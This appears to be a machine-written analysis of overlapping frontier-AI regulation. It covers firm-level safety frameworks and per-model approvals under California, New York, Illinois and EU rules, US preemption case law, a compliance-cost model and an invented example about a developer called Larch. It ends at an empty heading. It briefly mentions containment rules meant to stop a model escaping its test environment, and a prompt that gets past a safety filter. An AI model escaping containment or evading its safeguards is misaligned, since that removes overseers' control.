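# Duplicated and conflicting obligations when frontier AI firm licences and model approvals overlap

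## Firm licences, model approvals and the rules now in force

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them. A government can regulate the company, through a licence to operate or a duty to follow company-wide safety rules. It can also regulate each model, through approval before release or conditions on its use. Where both kinds of rule exist, or several governments apply them, a developer may have to prove the same thing many times and may be unable to obey one rule without breaking another. Most of the rules are new. Of the three US state laws on frontier AI, only California's was in force in early December 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

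The state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and only large frontier developers have the heavier duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and EU officials can designate smaller models too.

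Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same threshold as SB 53, would almost certainly have missed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have a law apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Their argument concerns the trigger, the fact that brings a company under a law, which is separate from what the law's duties attach to. SB 53's trigger is based partly on a model's training, for example, but its main duty binds the whole company.

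A firm licence is a permission or set of standing duties that applies to the developer as an organisation and covers all its frontier models. The term includes a duty to write and follow a safety framework, even where no official issues a licence. A model approval is permission to train, release or keep offering one particular model, usually with conditions. Similarly, a drug maker must satisfy inspectors about its plant and also get approval for each drug made there. Both checks matter because a clean plant can produce a drug that does not work, and a drug that did well in trials can be contaminated during production.

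Licences could also be required at other points. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a scheme in which Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A legislator could instead require a single licence before development starts, with conditions that run through to release, or require a licence only for release and make it depend on how securely the developer had trained the model. The last design would blur the distinction between firm licences and model approvals, because a regulator would be judging the company's past conduct to decide on one product.

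Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that both licenses frontier developers and approves each of their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime the same year. Legislatures have mostly enacted disclosure requirements instead. New York came closest to regulating models directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* reports that the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that provision. Evidence about overlap therefore has to come from partial regimes, bills, and industries such as medicines and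 aviation, which have had both firm licences and product approvals for decades.

### Duties on the firm

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it became operative on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that applies to its frontier models. In it the developer describes, among other things:

- how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does about them
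- how it reviews those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it responds to safety incidents
- how its internal governance makes sure that staff carry all this out.

The catastrophic risks in question are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. Once published, however, the framework binds the developer, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

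Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced almost all of the original text with text modelled on California's law and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill of June 2025.

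New York's Act, unlike SB 53, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and have paid their share of the office's costs. This is the closest the state laws come to a firm licence, but it works as a register with a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the Act sets no safety standard that a developer must meet before the office accepts it. The office can, however, write further rules. The specific penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. The daily fines come to $365,000 over a full year, for a company with revenue above half a billion dollars.

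Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal title, contains a nearly identical filing rule that applies from 1 January 2027, with yearly renewal. Developers must publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. A yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, becomes mandatory on the same date. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports on whether it has substantially complied, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Examining how a company runs its controls is close to a plant inspection, although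 a private firm does it and no licence depends on the result. A federal version may arrive sooner, since the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

In the EU, the firm-level duty comes through the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code sets out one way to meet the duties that the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter undertakes to write a framework for managing systemic risk across its models and to keep it up to date. A developer that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show that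 it does so by other means.

### Duties on each model

The state laws also require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system card that laboratories already publish with a new model can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

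The developer posts the report on its own website and can release the model immediately. No official has to read the report first. The report depends heavily on the firm-level obligations, because it summarises assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. In Illinois, a large developer must summarise these assessments during 2027, but the state does not require the framework until 2028. The framework that California already requires will probably fill this gap.

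The EU Code's equivalent is the Model Report, which a signatory developer gives to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it places a model with systemic risk on the market. The developer describes its evaluations and safeguards in the report and explains why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This gives the regulator a reasoned safety case, which is more than the American states require, but the developer does not need approval before it releases the model.

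Federal pre-release review in the United States is harder to classify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. The White House set up a framework by executive order in June 2026, which CSIS describes as voluntary. By December, the practice looked less voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the United States already has something like model approval, without a statute that defines the test or the grounds for refusal.

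The table sorts the main duties by layer.

| Layer | Regime | What the developer does | Official permission needed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | California SB 53 | Publishes and follows a safety framework | No | 1 January 2026 |
| Firm | New York RAISE Act | Publishes and follows a safety framework | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Firm | New York RAISE Act | Files a disclosure statement and pays a share of costs | No safety decision, but a current filing is a condition of operating | 1 January 2027 |
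| Firm | Illinois SB 315 | Files a disclosure statement and pays a fee | No safety decision, but a current filing is a condition of operating | 1 January 2027 |
| Firm | Illinois SB 315 | Publishes and follows a safety framework; hires an independent auditor each year | No | 1 January 2028 |
| Firm | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Writes and follows a safety and security framework | No | Underlying AI Act duties: 2 August 2025 |
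| Model | California SB 53 | Publishes a transparency report by the time of release | No | 1 January 2026 |
| Model | New York RAISE Act | Publishes a transparency report by the time of release | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Model | Illinois SB 315 | Publishes a transparency report by the time of release, with machine-readable risk summaries | No | 1 January 2027 |
| Model | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Gives the AI Office a Model Report | No | Underlying AI Act duties: 2 August 2025 |
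| Model | US federal pre-release review | Gives CAISI access for testing, by agreement | Not by statute | Agreements with five developers by June 2026 |

A few duties are hard to classify as firm-level or model-level. All three state laws require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries concern what particular models can do, but they are due on a company-wide schedule and cover models that the company may never release. Incident reports are also hard to classify, because an incident may involve one model but result from a weakness in the company's security.

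### Proposals, and the case for both layers

Bills in Congress go further than the laws in force. H.R. 9925, which six House members introduced on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require large developers to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit, and would send federally licensed private verifiers into the very largest (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators discussed pairing a duty of care on developers with a government power to block unsafe models, according to an 11 September report (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026), but the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new in December, is the plainest proposal for model approval, since a developer would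 need permission before releasing each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime, though it would license models rather than firms. They also report that a revised FRONTIER Act, like the MONITOR Act, now includes a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models.

A legislator might want both layers because each covers risks that the other misses. Model weights can be stolen during training, long before there is a release to approve, and Smith warns that rules aimed only at deployment would leave that period uncovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the handling of secret algorithms and the watch for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems, neither of which is a property of any model. A check on the company can cover such risks once for all its models, but it cannot establish what a particular model can do. Two models built by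 the same company under the same framework may differ sharply in how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, and only tests on each will show it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements should concern model properties, but would include them in a regime built around the company, partly because nobody has found a reliable technical marker for dangerous models. Smith would make permission to release depend on evaluations, while conceding that in 2024 the science of evaluation was at a very early stage. Weak tests are a poor basis for approval, and also a reason to want a competent company behind the model when a test misses something. The two checks overlap, however, because an official deciding whether a model is safe to release will want to know who can access its weights, which the company will already have explained in its framework.

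## How duplication, conflict and mere difference are told apart

A developer that has to explain who can access a model's weights both in its safety framework and to the official who approves the model has some extra paperwork. If the official sets a different access rule as a condition of approval, the developer may have to rebuild part of its security. If the condition forbids something that another law requires, the developer will have to break either the condition or the law. People loosely call all three cases conflicting rules, but a shared form would remove the extra paperwork without helping a developer that cannot obey both rules.

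### Five cases

Two rules about the same conduct can relate in five ways. The table gives an invented example of each, roughly in order of severity.

| Case | Invented example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two agencies each require the same yearly security test of the servers that hold model weights | Run the test once and report it twice, if both agencies accept it |
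| Stricter and laxer duty | Keep usage logs for at least one year; keep them for at least five | Keep them for five years |
| Costly combination | Fix every known fault before release; have outsiders test the exact version that goes on sale | Fix, then test, and start again if the test finds a new fault |
| Conflict | Keep logs for at least five years; delete them after one | Break one rule or leave a market |
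| Defeated purpose | A federal rule lets developers choose among safeguards so that officials can compare them; a state requires one particular safeguard | Obey both, which ruins the comparison |

Let A be the set of actions that one rule allows and B the set that the other allows. The rules conflict when no action belongs to both sets (A ∩ B = ∅). For the logs, if t is the number of years the developer keeps them, the retention rule allows t ≥ 5 and the deletion rule allows t ≤ 1, so no value of t satisfies both. If the other rule had instead been to keep logs for at least one year, its set would have contained every value the retention rule allows, and keeping the logs for five years would have satisfied both. Deadlines for reporting incidents mostly work like this, because a report that meets the earliest deadline also meets the others.

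Two obligations are duplicates when the same actions satisfy both, leaving aside who receives the proof. They form a costly combination when some actions satisfy both but each can also be met in ways that break the other, and the cheapest way to satisfy both costs far more than obeying either alone. No natural threshold marks where such a cost becomes prohibitive. A company with $500 million in revenue might absorb an expense that would make a smaller one give up.

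The result also depends on how precisely one describes the action. If the deletion rule covers only personal data, the developer can strip out names and account details after a year and keep the rest for five, which removes the conflict. The conflict also disappears if the deletion rule protects only users in one country and the developer stores their logs separately, or if the rule exempts records that another law requires. Logs are easy to divide in this way, but a developer has less room to make a local version of a model when the rules concern how it is trained, because the same weights normally serve users everywhere.

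Checking rules two at a time can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a developer may appoint only one auditor. State X accepts auditors P and Q, state Y accepts Q and R, and state Z accepts P and R. Any two states have an auditor in common, but no auditor is acceptable to all three. If the developer may appoint two auditors, it can comply with all three states by paying a second fee.

### When compliance is impossible

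American courts have had to draw these distinctions because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state rule has no effect if it conflicts with a federal one. Congress sometimes spells out which state rules it displaces. Where it has not, judges ask whether obeying both rules is impossible, or whether the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. These tests apply only between federal and state law, so they would not help a developer that faced incompatible rules in California and Illinois, or in the United States and the European Union. The judges' reasoning is still useful for telling duplication, conflict and mere difference apart.

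The impossibility test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963). California barred the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil by weight. Under federal orders for South Florida, maturity depended on picking date, size and weight, not oil content, so some federally certified fruit failed the California test. The Court said that complying with both rules would have been a "physical impossibility" if the federal orders had forbidden avocados with more than 7% oil. As things stood, growers could comply with both by leaving the fruit on the trees past the earliest federal picking date until it had enough oil, which was at worst costly. One variety reached 8% only when it was past its prime, but the Court set it aside because it travelled too badly to sell profitably in California anyway.

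The growers also argued that a federal certificate should protect their fruit from stricter state rules. The Court disagreed, though it accepted that no state may completely exclude federally licensed commerce. By the same reasoning, federal approval of an AI model would not by itself free the developer from stricter state conditions. Congress would have to say so, or the state rule would have to fail one of the two tests.

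Conflict is harder to identify when a company needs a regulator's permission to comply. Drug manufacturers, for example, usually need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any label change. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a patient argued that state law required a stronger warning on a brand-name drug. The Supreme Court found that Wyeth, the manufacturer, could have obeyed both state and federal law, because FDA regulations let brand-name manufacturers strengthen a warning immediately and notify the agency at the same time. The FDA could have reversed the change later, but Wyeth had no "clear evidence" that it would have.

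Two years later, in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide for several years. State law required a stronger warning, but federal law required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name label. The FDA argued that the manufacturers should have asked it to help change both labels. The Court held, by five votes to four, that being able to ask did not make it possible to comply with both laws. The test was whether a manufacturer could "independently" do what state law required, and a company that depends on an agency's judgement cannot. The majority reasoned that otherwise hardly any conflict would count as real, since a company can always ask Congress to change the law.

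Mensing and Demahy argued that a company claiming impossibility should have to show that the FDA would have refused. The Court called this a fair argument but rejected it. For brand-name drugs, however, it adopted something close to that standard in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). A manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA said it would not approve the change. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

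An approval condition could put an AI developer in the same position. Suppose a federal regulator approves a model with a fixed set of safeguards, and a state then requires a stronger filter against questions about biological weapons. If the developer may add the filter at once and notify the regulator, it can obey both, as Wyeth could. If it must first wait for permission, *Mensing* suggests that the state rule would be preempted, even if the regulator would have agreed within a day. Those who draft approval conditions would therefore partly decide how much state law survives, perhaps without intending to. Letting developers make safety improvements immediately would avoid most of this problem and also help with faults that need a quick fix. Pesticide makers have faced a similar restriction. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup* recounts Monsanto's argument that it could not add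 a warning to its weedkiller Roundup without federal approval. The Court ruled for the company in June 2026, but it relied on an express preemption clause.

A company can almost always avoid breaking two restrictions by withdrawing the product. The US Supreme Court decided whether this counts as compliance in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett took sulindac, a generic painkiller made by Mutual, and had a reaction that destroyed or left open wounds on at least 60% of her body surface. A jury awarded her more than $21 million because it found the drug unreasonably dangerous under New Hampshire law. Mutual could not change the drug's composition, and federal law forbade it to change the label. An appeals court upheld the award because Mutual could have obeyed both laws by not making sulindac at all.

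The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, again by five votes to four. The majority said impossibility would become "all but meaningless" if stopping sales counted as compliance, because the companies in every earlier impossibility case could have stopped selling. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that compliance was not literally impossible, since Mutual could have stopped doing business in New Hampshire or paid the damages. He would still have let a company argue that a forced withdrawal defeated the federal law's purpose, and he thought this argument was stronger for more medically valuable drugs. But he saw no convincing evidence that losing sulindac in one state would defeat that purpose.

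Breyer's reading is more literal, but it makes the set test almost useless. If "do not sell" belongs to both A and B, two restrictions on a product can never conflict, and only a duty to supply the product could create a conflict. The majority in effect removes withdrawal from both sets before comparing them, so on its view two obligations conflict when a company can meet one only by breaching the other or by leaving the market.

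The majority left aside laws that directly prohibit a sale, and this exception may matter more for frontier AI than for drugs. A release ban like the one dropped from New York's RAISE Act would itself require the developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. If a federal agency had approved the same model, the developer would not face two incompatible duties, because an approval permits release without requiring it. To challenge the ban, the developer would have to argue that the state had defeated the purpose of the federal approval, perhaps citing the remark in *Florida Lime* about excluding licensed commerce.

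### When one rule defeats another's purpose

The leading example of a defeated purpose is *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). A 1984 federal standard required carmakers to phase in passive restraints, which protect passengers without any action on their part, starting with 10% of vehicles for the 1987 model year. Carmakers could choose airbags, automatic seat belts or other devices. Alexis Geier sued Honda because her car had no airbag. Putting an airbag in every car would easily have satisfied both federal law and a state duty to install airbags.

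The Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that federal law displaced the state duty. Federal regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices, phased in gradually, and had made the standard conditional in a way that encouraged states to pass seat belt laws. A state duty to install airbags would have worked against these aims. The Court also gave weight to the Transportation Department's own account of its aims, as the opinion in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company, Inc* explains. The dissenters objected to an "unprecedented use of inferences from regulatory history and commentary", as quoted in the Federalist Society's summary.

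The set test would have classified the duties in *Geier* as one stricter and one laxer, because airbags were among the devices the federal standard allowed. It would give the same result for *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), which concerned a later version of the same standard. Carmakers could fit either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt on certain rear inner seats, and Thanh Williamson died in a seat with only a lap belt. This time the Court allowed the state claim, because preserving the carmakers' choice was not a significant federal objective.

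The two cases differ in why the federal rule left a choice. Officials may have wanted variety, or they may have seen no need to insist on a particular answer. The same question would arise if a federal agency let AI developers choose their own safeguards and a state then required one of them. The agency could make the answer much clearer by stating its reason when it wrote the rule.

It is hard to predict how the present Supreme Court would treat such a claim. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the obstacle test in his separate opinion in *Wyeth*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, placed Justice Neil Gorsuch close to Thomas on preemption, and counted Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh as favouring broader standards. The impossibility test is the safer basis for an argument, although fewer disputes will meet it.

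### What duplication costs

Duplication forces nobody to break the law, but it does cost money, and a simple model helps to show where the money goes. Suppose that a developer faces r regimes. Each requires an assessment of the firm, which costs F a year, and an assessment of each model, which costs m. The developer releases n models a year. If it does all the work separately for each regime, its yearly cost is:

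r(F + nm)

As an illustration, if four regimes each require a $2 million firm-level assessment and a $1 million assessment for each of six models a year, the total cost is 4 × ($2 million + $6 million) = $32 million, compared with $8 million under a single regime. Of the extra $24 million, $6 million comes from repeating the firm-level assessment and $18 million from repeating the model-level assessments.

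Model-level duplication grows fastest because it rises with both the number of regimes and the number of releases. If the developer releases 12 models instead of six, its firm-level bill stays at $8 million, but its model-level bill doubles from $24 million to $48 million. Firm-level costs exceed model-level costs only when a developer releases fewer than F/m models a year, which is two in this example. n may be larger than the number of new model names, since the state laws also count substantially modified versions as releases.

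Now suppose that a share s of the evidence prepared for one regime is good enough for the others. The developer pays the full cost once, and for each further regime it pays only the part that it must redo:

(F + nm) × [1 + (r − 1)(1 − s)]

| Share of evidence reused | Yearly cost with four regimes and six models |
|---|---|
| None | $32 million |
| 50% | $20 million |
| 65% | $16.4 million |
| 90% | $10.4 million |
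| All | $8 million |

Sharing model-level evidence would save the developer more than sharing firm-level evidence. It would pay $14 million if the four regimes shared only their model-level evidence, compared with $26 million if they shared only their firm-level evidence, even if they shared all of it. A government that wants to cut the cost of overlap should therefore look first at repeated model evaluations, unless developers release very few models or the firm-level work is unusually expensive.

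The formula leaves out delay, which may matter more to a developer than fees. Four 30-day reviews hold up a release for 30 days if they run at the same time, but for 120 days if they run one after another. The formula also leaves out the work of finding out which rules apply, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes as especially unclear for firms that operate across borders. It can also overstate waste, because it gives repeated work no value. A second team that tests a model independently may find a danger that the first team missed, and reusing the first team's results would lose that benefit.

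### A count from Canada

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, tried to count the overlaps and conflicts across a whole set of Canadian AI rules. Etemad extracted 127 requirements from the laws and policies of the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. For each one, Etemad recorded what it required, when it applied, who had to comply, by what date, and how the government enforced it. Comparing the entries across jurisdictions, Etemad found 23 overlapping requirements and two potential conflicts. The paper promotes a compliance framework that shares its name with Etemad's company, so the author has an interest in finding overlaps that a single framework could handle.

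Neither of the two potential conflicts is a conflict under the set test. Federal rules suggest that outside experts should review high-impact systems, while Ontario emphasises internal governance, and an organisation can do both. Quebec's rules cover automated decisions about people even when the federal rules would treat the system as low-risk, but an organisation can comply with both by following Quebec's stricter duty. Etemad attributes the lack of conflict partly to efforts by Canada's privacy commissioners to harmonise their approaches, but also notes that provincial AI regulation is at an early stage. In July 2026, Ontario's AI provisions still lacked detailed regulations, and British Columbia had only unenforceable principles.

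The count of 23 out of 127 probably understates the overlap, because several of the 23 are groups of similar duties, such as giving notice to people affected by an AI system, which recurs in all five jurisdictions. Etemad also reports that at 15 organisations, complying separately with each jurisdiction took 12 to 16 weeks per system, and 60–70% of the documents' content overlapped. If a frontier developer could reuse that share of its evidence, its bill in the earlier example would fall by about half. But repeating a paragraph costs much less than repeating a test, so the real saving could be quite different. The paper's claim that a unified approach takes only six to eight weeks is based on hypothetical scenarios.

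The counts are rough. Etemad puts the number of requirements in the main federal directive at 47, but the paper's seven categories add up to 57. The rules also mostly bind public bodies and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. Few organisations would fall under all of them, whereas a frontier developer releasing one model everywhere is in a different position.

Reading the texts side by side can find duties that plainly match or contradict each other, but it is less good at finding problems that appear only when someone tries to comply. Etemad describes four further kinds of conflict, including one between bias testing and privacy. An organisation needs data on people's characteristics to test a system for bias, while privacy law may restrict collecting it. Voluntary disclosure and synthetic data may help, which would make complying with both duties expensive rather than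 impossible. Another conflict concerns the definition of fairness. Several common statistical measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when the predicted outcome is more frequent in one group than in another. Canadian regulations do not specify which measure to use, so organisations can choose for now. If two provinces each prescribed a different one, an organisation operating in both might be unable to comply with both rules.

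## A firm-wide safety framework against the conditions on one model

Even under a single government, a frontier developer's own safety framework could conflict with the conditions for approving one of its models. No statute yet attaches conditions to model approvals, so any examples of them are hypothetical.

### Who can change each rule

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that never publishes a framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time without anyone's consent. If it makes a "material modification", which the Act does not define, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act appears to let the developer follow the new version before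 it publishes the justification.

An approval condition is a rule that the regulator writes for one model and that only the regulator can relax. The closest American provision is the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it in July 2026. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, or allow it to run only with specified safeguards. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors and, unless its terms provided otherwise, cover any version the developer made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations up to ten years in prison. An order would last at most 45 days at first and then 90 days at a time, so it would be a temporary restriction rather than a standing condition of release.

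A developer caught between its own framework and an approval condition can often resolve the conflict by rewriting the framework. Under SB 53, therefore, the two will rarely conflict in the strict sense. The developer has less freedom where an outside standard limits what it may write. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to keep their frameworks "state-of-the-art" and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable.

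### Thresholds and tests

SB 53 lets each developer define the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. The EU Code is more specific and requires developers to set measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A regulator that approves models would probably want one threshold for every company. Suppose a developer's framework requires an extra safeguard once a model raises novices' success rate on a weapons-related task by 20 percentage points, and the approval requires it at 10. The developer can satisfy both by adding the safeguard at 10.

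Planning is harder when the two thresholds measure different things. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could stay below every capability tier in its developer's framework and still fail that test because it is not very useful. The developer can still comply by passing both tests, but passing one would be weak evidence that it would pass the other.

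A developer may also have to test for the same risk in two different ways. The EU Code requires evaluations that draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and it suggests 20 business days is enough for most of them. If a regulator requires its own test so that it can compare companies, running the two in sequence could double that time. Both testing teams will want the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and each extra team with that access adds security risk. When the results differ, the developer has to act on the worse result.

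A regulator might keep its test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. But the EU Code requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer that never saw the questions could not supply these samples, although the regulator could send them directly to the EU's AI Office.

### Urgent fixes and revised frameworks

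In a framework, the developer has to explain how it responds to safety incidents, and it may promise a fix within a set time. But an approval covers the version the regulator examined, and may forbid changes until the regulator has reviewed them. The EU Code contains a mild form of this rule. If a deliberate change to a model requires a new Model Report, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it offers the changed model.

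This rule covers only changes that give the developer reason to think its earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds, so it should not usually apply to a narrow security patch. However, the Code's examples include capabilities that have changed materially through further post-training, and retraining a model to refuse more requests is post-training. A developer may deliver the updated paperwork up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still assess the risk before making the change.

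The developer could take the model offline while it waits. Under the US Supreme Court's reasoning about drugs, this would count as leaving the market, not complying. A few weeks offline is less drastic than abandoning a medicine, and it may be the right response to a serious flaw. But if the flaw is small and hospitals or power companies depend on the model, switching it off could do more harm than leaving it on.

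A developer may also change its framework after an approval has cited it. Suppose an approval requires the developer to follow version 3 of its framework, and the developer then adopts version 4. It must comply with version 4 because that is now its published framework, and with version 3 because the approval cites it. A company with four models, each approved under a different version, could have to follow four old versions as well as the current one. The approval could instead refer to the framework "as amended", but the developer could then loosen the approval's conditions by editing the framework. A regulator might accept stricter amendments automatically and insist on reviewing looser ones, but someone would still have to decide which amendments are stricter, and replacing one test with another may be neither stricter nor looser.

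Revising its safety framework should seldom leave a developer with no lawful option, because the developer writes version 4 itself and can add a transitional rule that keeps version 3 in force for models approved under it.

### Secret conditions and shared security

SB 53 requires a developer to publish any generally applicable restrictions on the use of a new model. If an approval required the model to refuse questions on a classified list of topics, publishing the list would breach the approval. The Act avoids this conflict by letting the developer redact what it must to protect national security or comply with other laws. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

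The FRONTIER Act has a similar redaction rule without that last qualification. Read literally, it would require a developer to describe a redaction even when the condition's existence was secret. The Under Secretary could probably fix this by regulation. The bill also lets a developer postpone its whole transparency report while it supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report on time. EU signatories may redact the Model Report they give the AI Office only where national security law requires it, so they could not redact a condition just because an official had marked it confidential for commercial reasons.

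Weight security is the clearest case of a condition on one model that binds the whole firm. The EU Code's measures include a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, background checks on staff who could access them, and intrusion detection on all networks and devices. A company's models usually share buildings, networks and engineers. If the approval for one model requires this level of protection, the company must either separate that model from the rest or raise security for all of them, and the official who handles that one approval in effect sets company policy.

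Containment rules, which are meant to stop a model from escaping its test environment, would probably have the same effect. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add them to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### An invented example

Suppose a company called Larch applies on 1 March to release a model, Larch 4. Its government makes large developers comply with their own frameworks, as California does, and also approves each model. Version 3 of Larch's framework requires an extra filter if a model raises novices' success rate on a biological task by 20 percentage points, whereas the regulator's threshold is 10. Larch 4 raises the rate by 14 points, so it needs the filter under the regulator's threshold but not under the framework.

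The regulator runs its own test for 20 business days and approves the model on 1 June, on these conditions:

- Larch adds the extra filter and keeps the list of blocked topics confidential.
- It follows version 3 of its framework.
- It stores the weights on servers that no more than 50 named employees can reach.
- It submits any change to the model or its filters for a 30-day review.

Larch releases the model on 1 July and adopts version 4 of the framework on 1 August. On 10 September, outside researchers find a prompt that gets past the filter. Version 4 gives Larch 48 hours to fix such a flaw.

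| Date | Problem | Class | What Larch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The application asks for a description of weight security that is already in the framework | Duplicate | Copies it |
| March to April | The regulator repeats Larch's biological test with a different method | Costly | Waits about four weeks |
| 1 June | The thresholds are 20 points and 10 points | Costly | Adds the filter, which satisfies both |
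| 1 June | Larch 4 shares its servers with three other models | Costly | Spends $20 million on securing all the servers, because separate ones would cost $30 million |
| 1 July | Larch must publish restrictions on use but keep the list of topics secret | Duplicate, given a redaction clause; otherwise impossible | Publishes a redacted version of the report it already owes |
| 1 August | Version 4 replaces a quarterly test that version 3 requires | Costly | Runs both tests on Larch 4 |
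| 12 September | The fix is due, but the review will last until 12 October | Impossible | Breaks one rule or suspends the model |

The size of the penalties would probably decide what Larch does about the flaw. Under the FRONTIER Act's rates, ignoring its framework for 30 days could cost Larch up to $30 million. Releasing the patch early could cost up to $300 million if the penalty matched the one for breaking an emergency order, which would give Larch a strong reason to leave the flaw unpatched.

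Larch could also amend its framework on 11 September to say that the 48 hours begin after any review the regulator requires. Under a rule like California's, it would have 30 days to publish the amendment and a justification. Larch would no longer be breaking either rule, but users could exploit the flaw for another month.

### How existing texts connect the layers

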